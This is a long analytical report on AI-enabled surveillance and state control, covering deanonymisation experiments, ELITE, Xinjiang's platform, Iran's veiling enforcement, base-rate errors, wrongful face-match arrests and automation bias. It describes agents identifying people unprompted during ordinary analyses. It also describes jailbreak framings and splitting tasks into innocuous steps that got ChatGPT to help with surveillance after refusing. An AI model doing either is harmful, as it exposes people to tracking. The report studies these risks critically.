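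Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, had AI agents repeat two well-known privacy failures. The first involved film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names. The researchers drew 1,000 customers at random, took a few of one customer's ratings, changed some of the scores by a star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. They then asked an agent to find that customer among the thousand. Given eight ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 99 per cent of the time, about as often as an older method designed for the task. Given only two, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the older method and 53.3 per cent for Claude 4.5.

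The second failure involved search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had searched for their own names and chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An AI agent with web access named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm. Because of how the researchers chose the histories, this one-in-four rate can't be applied to ordinary users. But the agent needed no special programming, and once a history has a name attached, every search in it about an illness or a debt can be linked to a known person.

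Agents also identified people without being asked. In a benchmark built by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases when it was asked for an ordinary analysis. Telling the agents to respect privacy suppressed this but made them worse at the task. An agency could therefore end up with names in data it had promised to keep anonymous, even if no official wanted them.

Newer models have replaced the ones used in all these experiments, so today's agents are probably better at matching. The experiments are still limited by their use of atypical test accounts.

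### Joining records into one profile

To put a person's records into one file, the operator has to decide which records belong to that person. This is easy when two databases share an identifier. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, points out that logging in to a delivery service with an X account even once may tie that account to a real name, and perhaps a home address, in data that federal agencies can buy. Making this link does not require AI. Ball uses the example in a hypothetical scenario about a crackdown on protesters.

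Movement can link records that share no identifier. Suppose Carrow's police want to know which unregistered phone travels in a certain car. Plate readers record the car at three places, each served by a different phone mast, and each mast has 2,000 of the city's million phones nearby when the car passes. After the first reading, any of 2,000 phones could be in the car. If the phones moved independently, about four of those would also be near the second mast when the car passed it, and the expected number near all three by chance would be 0.008. A phone that appears at all three is therefore very likely to be in the car. Real commuters share routes, so the police would need more readings, preferably at odd hours.

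Language models help with free-text records. A model can compare a complaint letter with a forum post and a police note, judge whether all three concern the same nurse, and write a summary of the combined file. Mistakes accumulate as the file grows. If each of five links has a 95 per cent chance of being correct and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is about 77 per cent. A wrong link puts a stranger's purchases or messages into the profile, and someone reading a fluent summary may have no reason to doubt that they belong there.

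It helps if every claim cites a source, as in the program that Khan and colleagues built, but the source does not always support the claim. When they used GPT-4o to check the program's correct answers about Reddit users, it judged that the cited comments supported the answer in only 69.4 per cent of cases. An officer who checked the citations would often find weak evidence for a true statement.

Governments had systems for linking records before language models existed. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) describes SKYNET, an NSA programme used in Afghanistan and Pakistan. SKYNET analysed communications metadata (records of contacts and movements, not content) from 55 million people to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. Ball, who helped report Edward Snowden's NSA leaks for the Guardian, argues that the agency's ambition to "collect it all" exceeded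 its ability to analyse the data in real time. Language models ease that limit most for messages and documents, which older statistical programs handled poorly.

### The price of watching every camera

In March 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, estimated the cost of having an AI model look through the footage from every surveillance camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every 10 seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame, and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. Tokens are the units AI companies use to measure and charge for a model's input and output.

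- One frame every 10 seconds is 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year, from each camera.
- With 100 million cameras, that makes 315 trillion frames a year.
- At 1,000 tokens a frame, the model takes in 315 quadrillion tokens.
- At $0.10 per million tokens, the bill is about $31.5 billion a year.

This comes to $315 a year for each camera, or 3.6 cents an hour. Stanley's figure from a year earlier was 10 cents an hour, which would raise the total to about $88 billion. The two estimates may assume different numbers of frames, so the difference between them does not show how fast prices fell.

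If the price of this analysis fell by 90% each year, the total bill would drop to $3.15 billion after one year and $315 million after two. A government could also save money by skipping frames in which nothing moves, or by starting with cameras it already controls. At Patel's price, Carrow could analyse all 20,000 of its cameras for $6.3 million a year.

However, one frame every 10 seconds could miss short events, such as two people exchanging a bag in three seconds. One frame a second would catch most exchanges but would cost $315 billion. The estimate also leaves out what AI companies charge for the text the model writes about each frame.

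The larger omissions concern access to the footage, not the model. Many of the 100 million cameras presumably belong to homes and businesses, so the government would need their owners' consent, a legal power to demand the footage, or a deal with the companies that store it. Even in Russia, which has fewer legal obstacles, many city cameras were not connected to a central system in late 2023.

The images would also have to be transmitted. At 100 kilobytes each, a plausible size for a compressed image, a year's frames would total 31.5 million terabytes. Keeping each one for a month would take about 2.6 million terabytes of storage. Analyzing the images inside the cameras would avoid most of this traffic, but each camera would need a suitable chip.

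People have to check the system's alerts. If one frame in a million triggered an alert, the system would produce over 860,000 a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 18,000 officers working eight-hour shifts every day. Patel's estimate makes a good case that a national government could afford to have machines watch the footage, but it doesn't include obtaining the footage or acting on the results. A government that searches the footage only after choosing a target avoids most of the follow-up work, so targeted searches of a mass archive seem the more likely use in the near term.

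### State monitoring tools and ChatGPT

In February 2025, as Hussain recounts, OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China. The users were building a tool to monitor social media for human rights demonstrations, and had used ChatGPT to debug the code, write sales pitches, translate protest announcements and analyse screenshots about Uyghur rights protests. Their promotional material described sending the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who monitored protests abroad.

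Sales material is weak evidence of what a product can do, so the case is better evidence of what the builders intended than of how well the tool worked. The builders used ChatGPT to help with programming and translation, not to run the surveillance itself. OpenAI could not take back the corrected code by closing the accounts.

China already has systems that could take in the output of such a tool. Hussain describes two of them. Sharp Eyes combines cameras, licence plate readers and geographic information. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and continuously checks for behaviour that the authorities associate with instability. Neither system depends on a language model, but adding one could allow them to examine people's messages and posts as well.

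Hussain's study, published in October 2026, tested how readily ChatGPT helps with surveillance. It used 110 prompts in seven categories, including camera networks, the profiling of individuals, surveillance code and automated monitoring. One category covered disinformation and censorship. Half the prompts were plain requests, and half were jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards, for example by presenting the request as fiction or academic research. Between March and May 2026, Hussain entered each prompt into ChatGPT's public website without logging in and judged by hand whether the answer gave substantive help.

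ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests, or 60 per cent, and with 40 of the 55 jailbreaks, or 73 per cent. When Hussain repeated the 22 failed plain requests with a standard jailbreak phrase in front, eight succeeded. ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (92 per cent) and least often with disinformation (44 per cent). Sometimes it refused and then helped anyway, as when it was asked about a government tool for suppressing protests. It declined to help identify dissidents, but then described how such a system would combine camera footage, phone metadata and social media to find organisers.

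These percentages describe this set of prompts and are little guide to how often ChatGPT would help in general. Hussain developed the prompts by trial and error and deliberately included ordinary technical tasks that have lawful uses, such as designing a face recognition system for many cameras. One person judged the answers, although two AI models agreed with 84.5 to 95.5 per cent of those judgements. The website did not show which version of the model was answering.

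The study also did not compare the answers with what a web search would find, and Hussain accepts that much of the information is probably available elsewhere. Many of the plain requests asked for only one paragraph, which would be of little use to a ministry. A state with good engineers gains little from such answers, but a state without them, or a private stalker, might gain more.

Refusals by AI models would not necessarily stop a determined operator. Lermen and colleagues' method splits deanonymisation into summarising, searching and ranking. Each step looks harmless on its own, so they doubt that AI companies can block deanonymisation.

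### Sparse data, disguise and people offline

People who write little are much harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films, split each person's posts between two artificial accounts and tried to match the accounts. When they accepted only guesses confident enough that 90 per cent were right, they correctly matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned just one film in both accounts and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more in both.

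A person becomes only somewhat harder to identify as the number of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn test, at the same threshold, the system found 68.3 per cent of matches among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 per cent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45 per cent among a million. A government can often reduce the number of candidates first, for example by considering only people whose phones were in the right city.

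Deception is harder to assess because researchers have mostly tested people who weren't trying to hide. Someone who invents a job and a home town could send the search towards the wrong profiles, but none of these experiments measured how well that works. NIST also left evasion out of its 2024 video test. According to MeriTalk's *NIST’s FIVE Report Reveals Complex Factors Behind Facial Recognition Technology*, NIST's Patrick Grother said after the earlier test that people who obscure their faces with sunglasses and caps were the hardest to identify. Algorithms have improved greatly since then, so a cap may no longer prevent identification.

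Someone who never posts anything leaves no writing for a language model to match, but they still have a face, probably have a phone and a car, and may be mentioned in friends' messages. Face recognition can name a person on camera only if the operator has a template of their face to compare. Even Russia's central biometric database covers less than half the population.

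## From watching people to controlling them automatically

Surveillance becomes control only when a system's output changes what a person can do. A file on a Carrow resident doesn't restrict anyone while it sits in a database. Control systems differ in how much a human still has to do before an output takes effect, and most cases fall into one of four degrees.

| Degree | What a human does before the action | Example in Carrow |
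|---|---|---|
| A human consults the system | Chooses the target and looks something up | A detective searches for a stabbing suspect's car |
| The system recommends | Approves or rejects a target the system proposes | A sergeant reads an alert and decides whether to send a patrol |
| The system acts unless a human objects | Nothing, unless they want to stop it | A phone block starts in an hour unless a supervisor cancels it |
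| The system acts alone | Nothing | The phone block starts at once |

When staff are too busy to read alerts, the outcome depends on what the system does without them. If a sergeant has to approve each patrol, an unread alert has no effect, but if phone blocks go ahead unless a supervisor cancels them, an unread alert cuts someone off. Approval can also become a formality. A sergeant with 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, and will probably approve most of them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six state AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and finds that human oversight fails when the people using a system do not comply with it.

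A single system can also be more automated at some steps than at others, so it helps to trace one output through to its consequence.

### ELITE and the Woodburn raid

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) finds people to deport with an app called ELITE, built by the data-analysis company Palantir. The *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) from ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, lists ELITE as in operation since June 2025. ELITE uses commercial language models to extract addresses from criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants, which are often hard to read. Officers then review the leads and decide which to pursue.

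A leaked user guide describes a more powerful tool. The app fills a map with potential deportation targets and gives a confidence score for each person's current address, as 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported in January 2026. The score runs up to 100, and each person's file includes a photograph, date of birth and immigration number, according to The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid*. An officer can select many people at once by drawing a shape on the map. Fortune (2026) reports that some of the addresses come from the health department, including data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

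An ICE officer testified that agents used the map to find densely populated targets, and would not bother with a house that had one pin and perhaps a 10 per cent chance that the person lived there. If an apartment block has 20 pins, each with a 10 per cent chance of being right, and the chances are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 people lives there. Poor data can therefore justify a raid from ICE's point of view, even though most of the pins are wrong and the other residents have to deal with the agents too.

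The testimony concerned a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025, described in Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. Agents went to an apartment complex based on "intelligence" from the Portland field office, and one of them called the complex "target rich" in a group chat. They read out licence plates at random to a colleague, who checked them against a database. When a man got into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, the agents followed it without confirming who was driving. An officer photographed one of the women they arrested and ran her face through a second app, Mobile Fortify, which returned a possible match and then, on another attempt, a different person.

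Agents arrested more than 30 farmworkers that day. *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (Bartholomew, 2025) reports that lawyers reached only five of them, and that by mid-December all five were free and their detentions had been declared unlawful. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction, finding that ICE had probably made unlawful warrantless arrests in Oregon. His opinion cites testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". It also notes that the map showed people with an "immigration nexus", which could include lawful immigrants who had since become citizens. The government appealed in April, according to *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* (Yoder, 2026).

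DHS says that ELITE is not a "high-impact" use of AI. FedScoop explains that the label applies when an output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. DHS argues that ELITE produces only tidied-up address data, which officers check before acting. That may be a fair description of the language models, but it is a poor one of the whole app, which puts the addresses on a map that agents use to choose where to make arrests. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) points out that the classification probably frees DHS from the risk controls that federal policy requires for high-impact AI. The paper also reports finding no public information on how accurate the app is or what safeguards govern human review.

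ELITE recommends people and places, but officers make every arrest. When an officer looks up someone ICE was already seeking, the app is only a reference tool. Woodburn shows that this human step may offer little protection, particularly as one agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports, citing five ICE officials, that the app comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone, including those of recruits whose background checks are incomplete.

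ELITE's data could also grow. Documents released in October 2026 show that ICE prepared voter records for possible use in ELITE, although Palantir says they were never added, according to Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*.

### The platform in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region of north-western China with 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The best account of how it works is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. They could not inspect the central system because they had no login, but they could reconstruct many of the app's screens and instructions.

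The platform takes in data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. It also collects data from petrol stations, where drivers have to swipe their identity cards before filling up. Officials enter a lot of data by hand. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 of them to visit households regularly, and the app prompts them to record details such as a person's height, blood type, bank account and use of any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp.

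Much of the analysis appears to consist of simple rules. The platform flags a mismatch if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner. It also flags people who stay abroad too long, whose phones drop off the network, or who are related to someone with a new phone number. Human Rights Watch concluded that the technology might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised, though it could not tell what algorithms the central system used. A state with enough data and officials can evidently build a far-reaching control system without much AI.

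When a household uses more electricity than usual, the platform sends an officer the dates and meter readings, and the officer goes to ask why. The app offers a menu of explanations, such as renovation work, new appliances or farming, and an option to report that the person has no explanation and is suspicious. The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further. At this step the system only recommends, and the officer has a real choice but makes it under pressure. The app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, and the authorities have detained officials they considered disloyal, so an officer who keeps clearing people takes a personal risk.

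Officers at checkpoints have less to decide. Some checkpoints use gates that recognise faces and secretly collect the identifying numbers of people's phones. When the platform finds a match, it sends the police an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately. A man called Alim told Human Rights Watch that he moved around freely for a week after his release from a detention centre, until an alarm went off as he entered a mall. Police explained that the list changed every day and advised him to avoid public places. After another alarm at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks.

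When the alarm stops people like Alim at a checkpoint, they can go further only if an official clears them. Here the platform comes closest to acting by default, with a human able to overrule it. Human Rights Watch describes these checkpoints as virtual fences, which confine some people to their home district, bar others from public places, and stop others from leaving China.

Later leaks connected the platform to large-scale detention. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published internal Chinese documents, including a police bulletin about one week in June 2017. That week the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to the camps they call education and training centres. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from the region.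 The platform had flagged one woman on the list because of four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's.

The bulletin covers one unusually harsh week, and officials still reviewed the names before detaining people. With results like these, however, the review seems to have rejected only a minority. (How many of the people flagged posed any danger is a question about false positives.)

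### Iran's headscarf enforcement

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public, and the authorities have used face recognition to identify women who do not, according to CIVICUS's *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society*. The police enforced the rule most systematically in cars, where they could enforce it with just a number plate and no face recognition.

Iran's police began a new campaign to enforce compulsory veiling with cameras on 15 April 2023. When a camera or an officer recorded an unveiled woman in a car, the police looked up the plate and sent a text message to the registered owner. Further violations could bring an order to take the car off the road for a set period, and then confiscation. Amnesty International reported the official figures for the first two months: almost a million warnings, 133,174 orders to immobilise vehicles, 2,000 confiscated cars and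 more than 4,000 "repeat offenders" referred to the courts.

Most of the campaign's reach came from its cheapest step, the text message, which costs almost nothing to send. The message tells the owner that the state has a record of the car and can take it away. It also punishes the wrong person if the owner was not in the car. A taxi driver or a father who fears losing his vehicle has a reason to make his passengers cover their hair, so he in effect enforces the rule for the state.

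In March 2025 the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran described an app called Nazer, which let the police and approved members of the public report unveiled women in vehicles, including taxis and ambulances. The user entered the plate, place and time, and the app then automatically alerted the police and sent the vehicle's owner a warning.

On this evidence, the warning texts belong at the top of the scale, because once a report was in the system, the message went out without an official considering the case. Confiscating a car still required police officers. It is much less clear how often cameras detected uncovered hair by themselves. Officials had reason to exaggerate what the technology could do, because women who believed in it might cover their hair even where no camera worked. But journalists in Tehran continued to report large numbers of women going unveiled in 2024 and 2025,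 so the million warnings reflect defiance as well as control.

### China's social credit system has no national score

China has no single national score for individuals. The term "social credit system" covers several separate programmes, most of which rely more on ordinary records and lists than on AI. Many people nevertheless believe that China gives every citizen a score that rises and falls with their behaviour and determines what they are allowed to do. Even academic work repeats a version of this belief, as when Sania and colleagues cite the system as an example of AI mass surveillance that collects large amounts of data for "behavioral scoring".

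Much of China's social credit system regulates companies by collecting records of their tax, safety and licensing violations. For individuals, the most consequential part is the Supreme People's Court's blacklist of people who have failed to obey a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt they could afford. Some cities have also experimented with scoring residents. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started residents at 1,000 points and adjusted their totals for things like traffic offences and volunteering. The score had no effect in other cities. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often mistook for a government score, is a private product of the payments company Ant.

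The blacklist is nevertheless a control system. A court decides whom to list, and software then automatically blocks those people from buying certain plane and train tickets. Nobody checks why a debtor needs to travel, even if it is for a funeral. Official figures for 2018 include 17.5 million refusals of plane tickets and 5.5 million of train tickets, with repeat attempts by the same person counted separately.

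This misconception draws attention to the wrong part of the Chinese state. Residents of Xinjiang had much more to fear from the police platform, which gave them no score they could look up and no rules for improving it.

### Does it prevent protest?

Governments that buy these systems presumably expect them to reduce unrest, and two studies of China suggest that the systems help rulers keep control. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested this for face recognition in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined data on 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that local governments bought more face recognition, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area.

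It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Places usually buy face recognition soon after unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and his co-authors therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which local governments can't control. They found that good protest weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought a lot of face recognition than in places that had not. They interpret this as evidence that the technology suppresses protest.

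Although the weather is random, cities' purchases of face recognition are not. A city that buys it may also send more officers into the streets or censor the internet more heavily, and either could help keep people at home on a sunny day. The authors tried to rule out other explanations, such as differences in wealth, but acknowledge that they could not estimate the technology's effect on unrest directly. Their measure of unrest also depends on news reports, so if a city became better at hiding protests at the same time as it bought cameras, the data would show fewer protests than there were.

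The political scientist Xu Xu studied an earlier generation of technology in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). Xu argues that a dictator who cannot identify serious opponents has to keep the whole population reasonably content, for instance by paying for schools and clinics. Surveillance lets the dictator identify and arrest those opponents, and spend less on everyone else.

To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a police information network that China built mainly in the 2000s. Counties joined at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had just joined with changes over the same period in counties that had not. After counties joined, their local governments arrested more political activists, spent more on public security and provided fewer public goods. The comparison is valid only if both groups of counties would otherwise have changed in the same way, and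 it could mislead if Beijing first connected the counties where it expected trouble.

Xu's results show that repression became more targeted, but not that protest fell. The network did not save money on policing in those years, which matters for whether rulers could eventually need fewer enforcers. The study predates the widespread use of face recognition, and neither study covers language models.

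The largest recent test came in November 2022, after the period covered by both studies. Following a deadly apartment fire in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid rules, some holding blank sheets of paper. China's surveillance system, one of the most extensive in the world, had not stopped them from gathering. But in the following days, police began calling and visiting people who had been there. Some of those people had covered their faces and believed that police had identified them through their phones.

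## Errors when a whole population is scanned

When software searches millions of people for something very rare, even a low error rate produces far more false positives than correct flags. Xinjiang's police platform, for example, flagged about 24,000 people in a single week. Few of them can have been planning violence, even if the platform worked as intended.

### One correct flag in a thousand

Suppose a government scans 100 million people to find 1,000 who are plotting an attack. Its software flags 99 per cent of the plotters and 1 per cent of everyone else. A second AI check of everyone flagged keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and clears 99 per cent of the false ones.

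| | Plotters | Innocent people | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | |
| Flags after the first check | 990 | 999,990 | 0.1% |
| Flags after the second check | 891 | about 10,000 | 8% |

After the first check, only about one flag in a thousand is right, even though the software classifies 99 per cent of the population correctly. The reason is the base rate, the share of people who are plotters to begin with, which is one in 100,000. The general formula is:

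share of flags that are right = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, h is the share of plotters the software catches, and f is the share of innocent people it flags. Because b is so small, most flags will be wrong unless f is tiny.

A million flags would overwhelm the police, because investigating them at 40 hours each would occupy about 22,000 officers for a year. The government could raise the threshold for a flag, but would then miss more plotters. The software would also probably be less accurate than this example assumes, because developers have few known plotters to train it on and no good way to count the ones it misses.

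Scans for more common problems produce a smaller share of false alarms. A school district in Lawrence, Kansas, used software called Gaggle to search pupils' files and messages for signs of danger. It produced more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and staff dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including over 200 set off by homework, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. The remaining alerts, just over a third, gave staff something to look into.

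At the same rates, Carrow, with its million residents, would have ten plotters and 10,000 innocent people flagged. Carrow also rescores everyone each night. The same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, because their records barely change from night to night. If the errors instead fell at random each night, 26 per cent of innocent residents would be flagged at least once within a month.

The second check greatly raises the share of correct flags, to 8 per cent, but still leaves 11 innocent people flagged for every plotter. This figure assumes that the two checks err independently, so that an innocent person wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. Suppose instead that a tenth of the false flags belong to people such as journalists and researchers who read extremist material for work, and that this reading misleads both checks.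 The second check then clears none of these 100,000 people, and the share of correct flags falls to 0.8 per cent.

Two checks often share errors because they use the same records. If a database attaches a stranger's messages to someone's file, both checks will use those messages. Different AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

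### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was holding a bag of crisps while he waited with three friends for a lift home after football practice. At 7.04 p.m. Omnilert, a program that searches the school district's camera images for guns, sent an alert about him. Safety staff cancelled it within two minutes, but police arrived at 7.23, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

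The police came because the school's principal, one of 15 people who received the alert, did not notice that it had been cancelled. The principal contacted the school's police officer, who called the local station. Maryland's inspector general for education found that enlarging the image on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message, The Baltimore Banner reported. The students' lawsuit says the responding officers also had the image but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

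The second check in the calculation above helps because both checks have to agree before anyone acts. At Kenwood, any one of several people could call the police, so each extra person alerted made the school less likely to ignore a real gun but made it more likely that someone would act on a false alarm.

According to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do". That was true in a narrow sense, because Omnilert deliberately sends people anything that could be a firearm, as it considers missing a real gun the worst outcome. The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. The lawsuit treats the rest as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That may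 overstate the error rate a little, since an alert about a police officer's own gun would be correct but need no response. The program still failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025.

### Arrests after a wrong face match

Police in the United States have wrongfully arrested at least 16 people after a false face match, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* (September 2026). The ACLU had counted 14 in April and 15 in June. These counts include only publicly known cases, and nobody knows how many searches American police run, so they can't be turned into an error rate.

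Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over bank frauds in North Dakota. She is now suing the city of Fargo and a detective (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the photograph on a fake identity card through Clearview AI's face search, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. The photograph on a fake card may not show the person who uses it. According to Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*, the West Fargo police didn't think the match justified charges but passed it to Fargo's detectives. Gulf News reports in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* that the detectives wrongly assumed the software had also checked the banks' surveillance pictures.

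US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. She was released in December, after her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Part of her detention in Tennessee was for probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct, so the face match may not account for all of it. Fargo's police have admitted errors, but no court has ruled on her claims.

Police often try to confirm a match by showing the suspect's photograph to a witness among pictures of other people. This check is not independent of the match, because the software chose the suspect for looking like the culprit, whereas police choose the other pictures to resemble the suspect. An innocent lookalike will therefore tend to stand out. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to such line-ups. One man, Jalil Richardson, spent 86 days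 in jail over a stolen car in Florida although his time cards put him at work in North Carolina. Reason could identify only one investigative step besides the software's match, a photo line-up (*He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, 2026).

Surveillance records can also clear people if the police use them. A face search matched Robert Dillon to the man who had tried to lure a child at a Florida restaurant, but a later search of plate-reader data found no trace of Dillon's car nearby around the day of the crime. An employee had also described the culprit as a regular customer, and Dillon lived five hours away. Police left all this out of their warrant application, according to his lawsuit, which the ACLU summarises in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

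In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued over his 2024 arrest for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling lets his lawsuit go ahead but does not decide it.

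### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software can also read every record correctly and still harm people because its operator gave it a bad rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office often had only a yearly total, so the scheme divided the total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

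Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, stopped working and then correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The scheme would average the income to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which the student earned nothing, and count A$13,000 as undeclared. The method worked only for people with steady incomes, and welfare recipients often have irregular ones. People who disputed a debt had to find payslips that were sometimes years old.

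In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was unlawful.

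Robodebt used simple arithmetic, but the Dutch tax authority also used a model that learned from past cases. From 2013, this model scored childcare benefit applications for risk, and staff examined the riskiest by hand. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The penalties were harsh because of a rule that humans applied. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of childcare costs had to return the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, even if only a small sum was missing. Officials also treated many parents as fraudsters on little evidence. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected and has since recognised more than 30,000 as victims. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities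 had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

A better model would only have changed which of these families lost their benefits. Extra checks would not have helped either if they applied the same rule.

### Why reviewers miss the errors

People tend to rely too much on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that usually warned them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to warn them of an event, they missed it 41 per cent of the time, while students without a computer missed the same events 3 per cent of the time. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments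 they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

Experience only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read breast scans shown with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced chose the right category for 82 per cent of scans when the suggested rating was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

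Reviewing face matches is particularly difficult because the software has already discarded everyone who looks clearly different. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave participants a photograph and a list of similar faces that software had picked from a passport database. Participants made errors in more than half of the tests with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist examiners did 20 percentage points better.

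Trust in a match can also change how someone interprets other evidence. In 2023 the face recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, identified Jason Killinger as a man banned from the premises, supposedly with 100 per cent certainty. Killinger had a valid driving licence with his name and photograph, but the police officer suspected that he had conspired with someone at the licensing office, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer arrested Killinger and later testified that he should not have.

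Reviewers may also start to ignore alerts when nearly all of them are false. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer in Carrow might therefore accept a convincing false alert and dismiss the week's one real plotter. Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's answer would probably help, but it would take up some of the time that automation is supposed to save.

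### When a flag creates its own evidence

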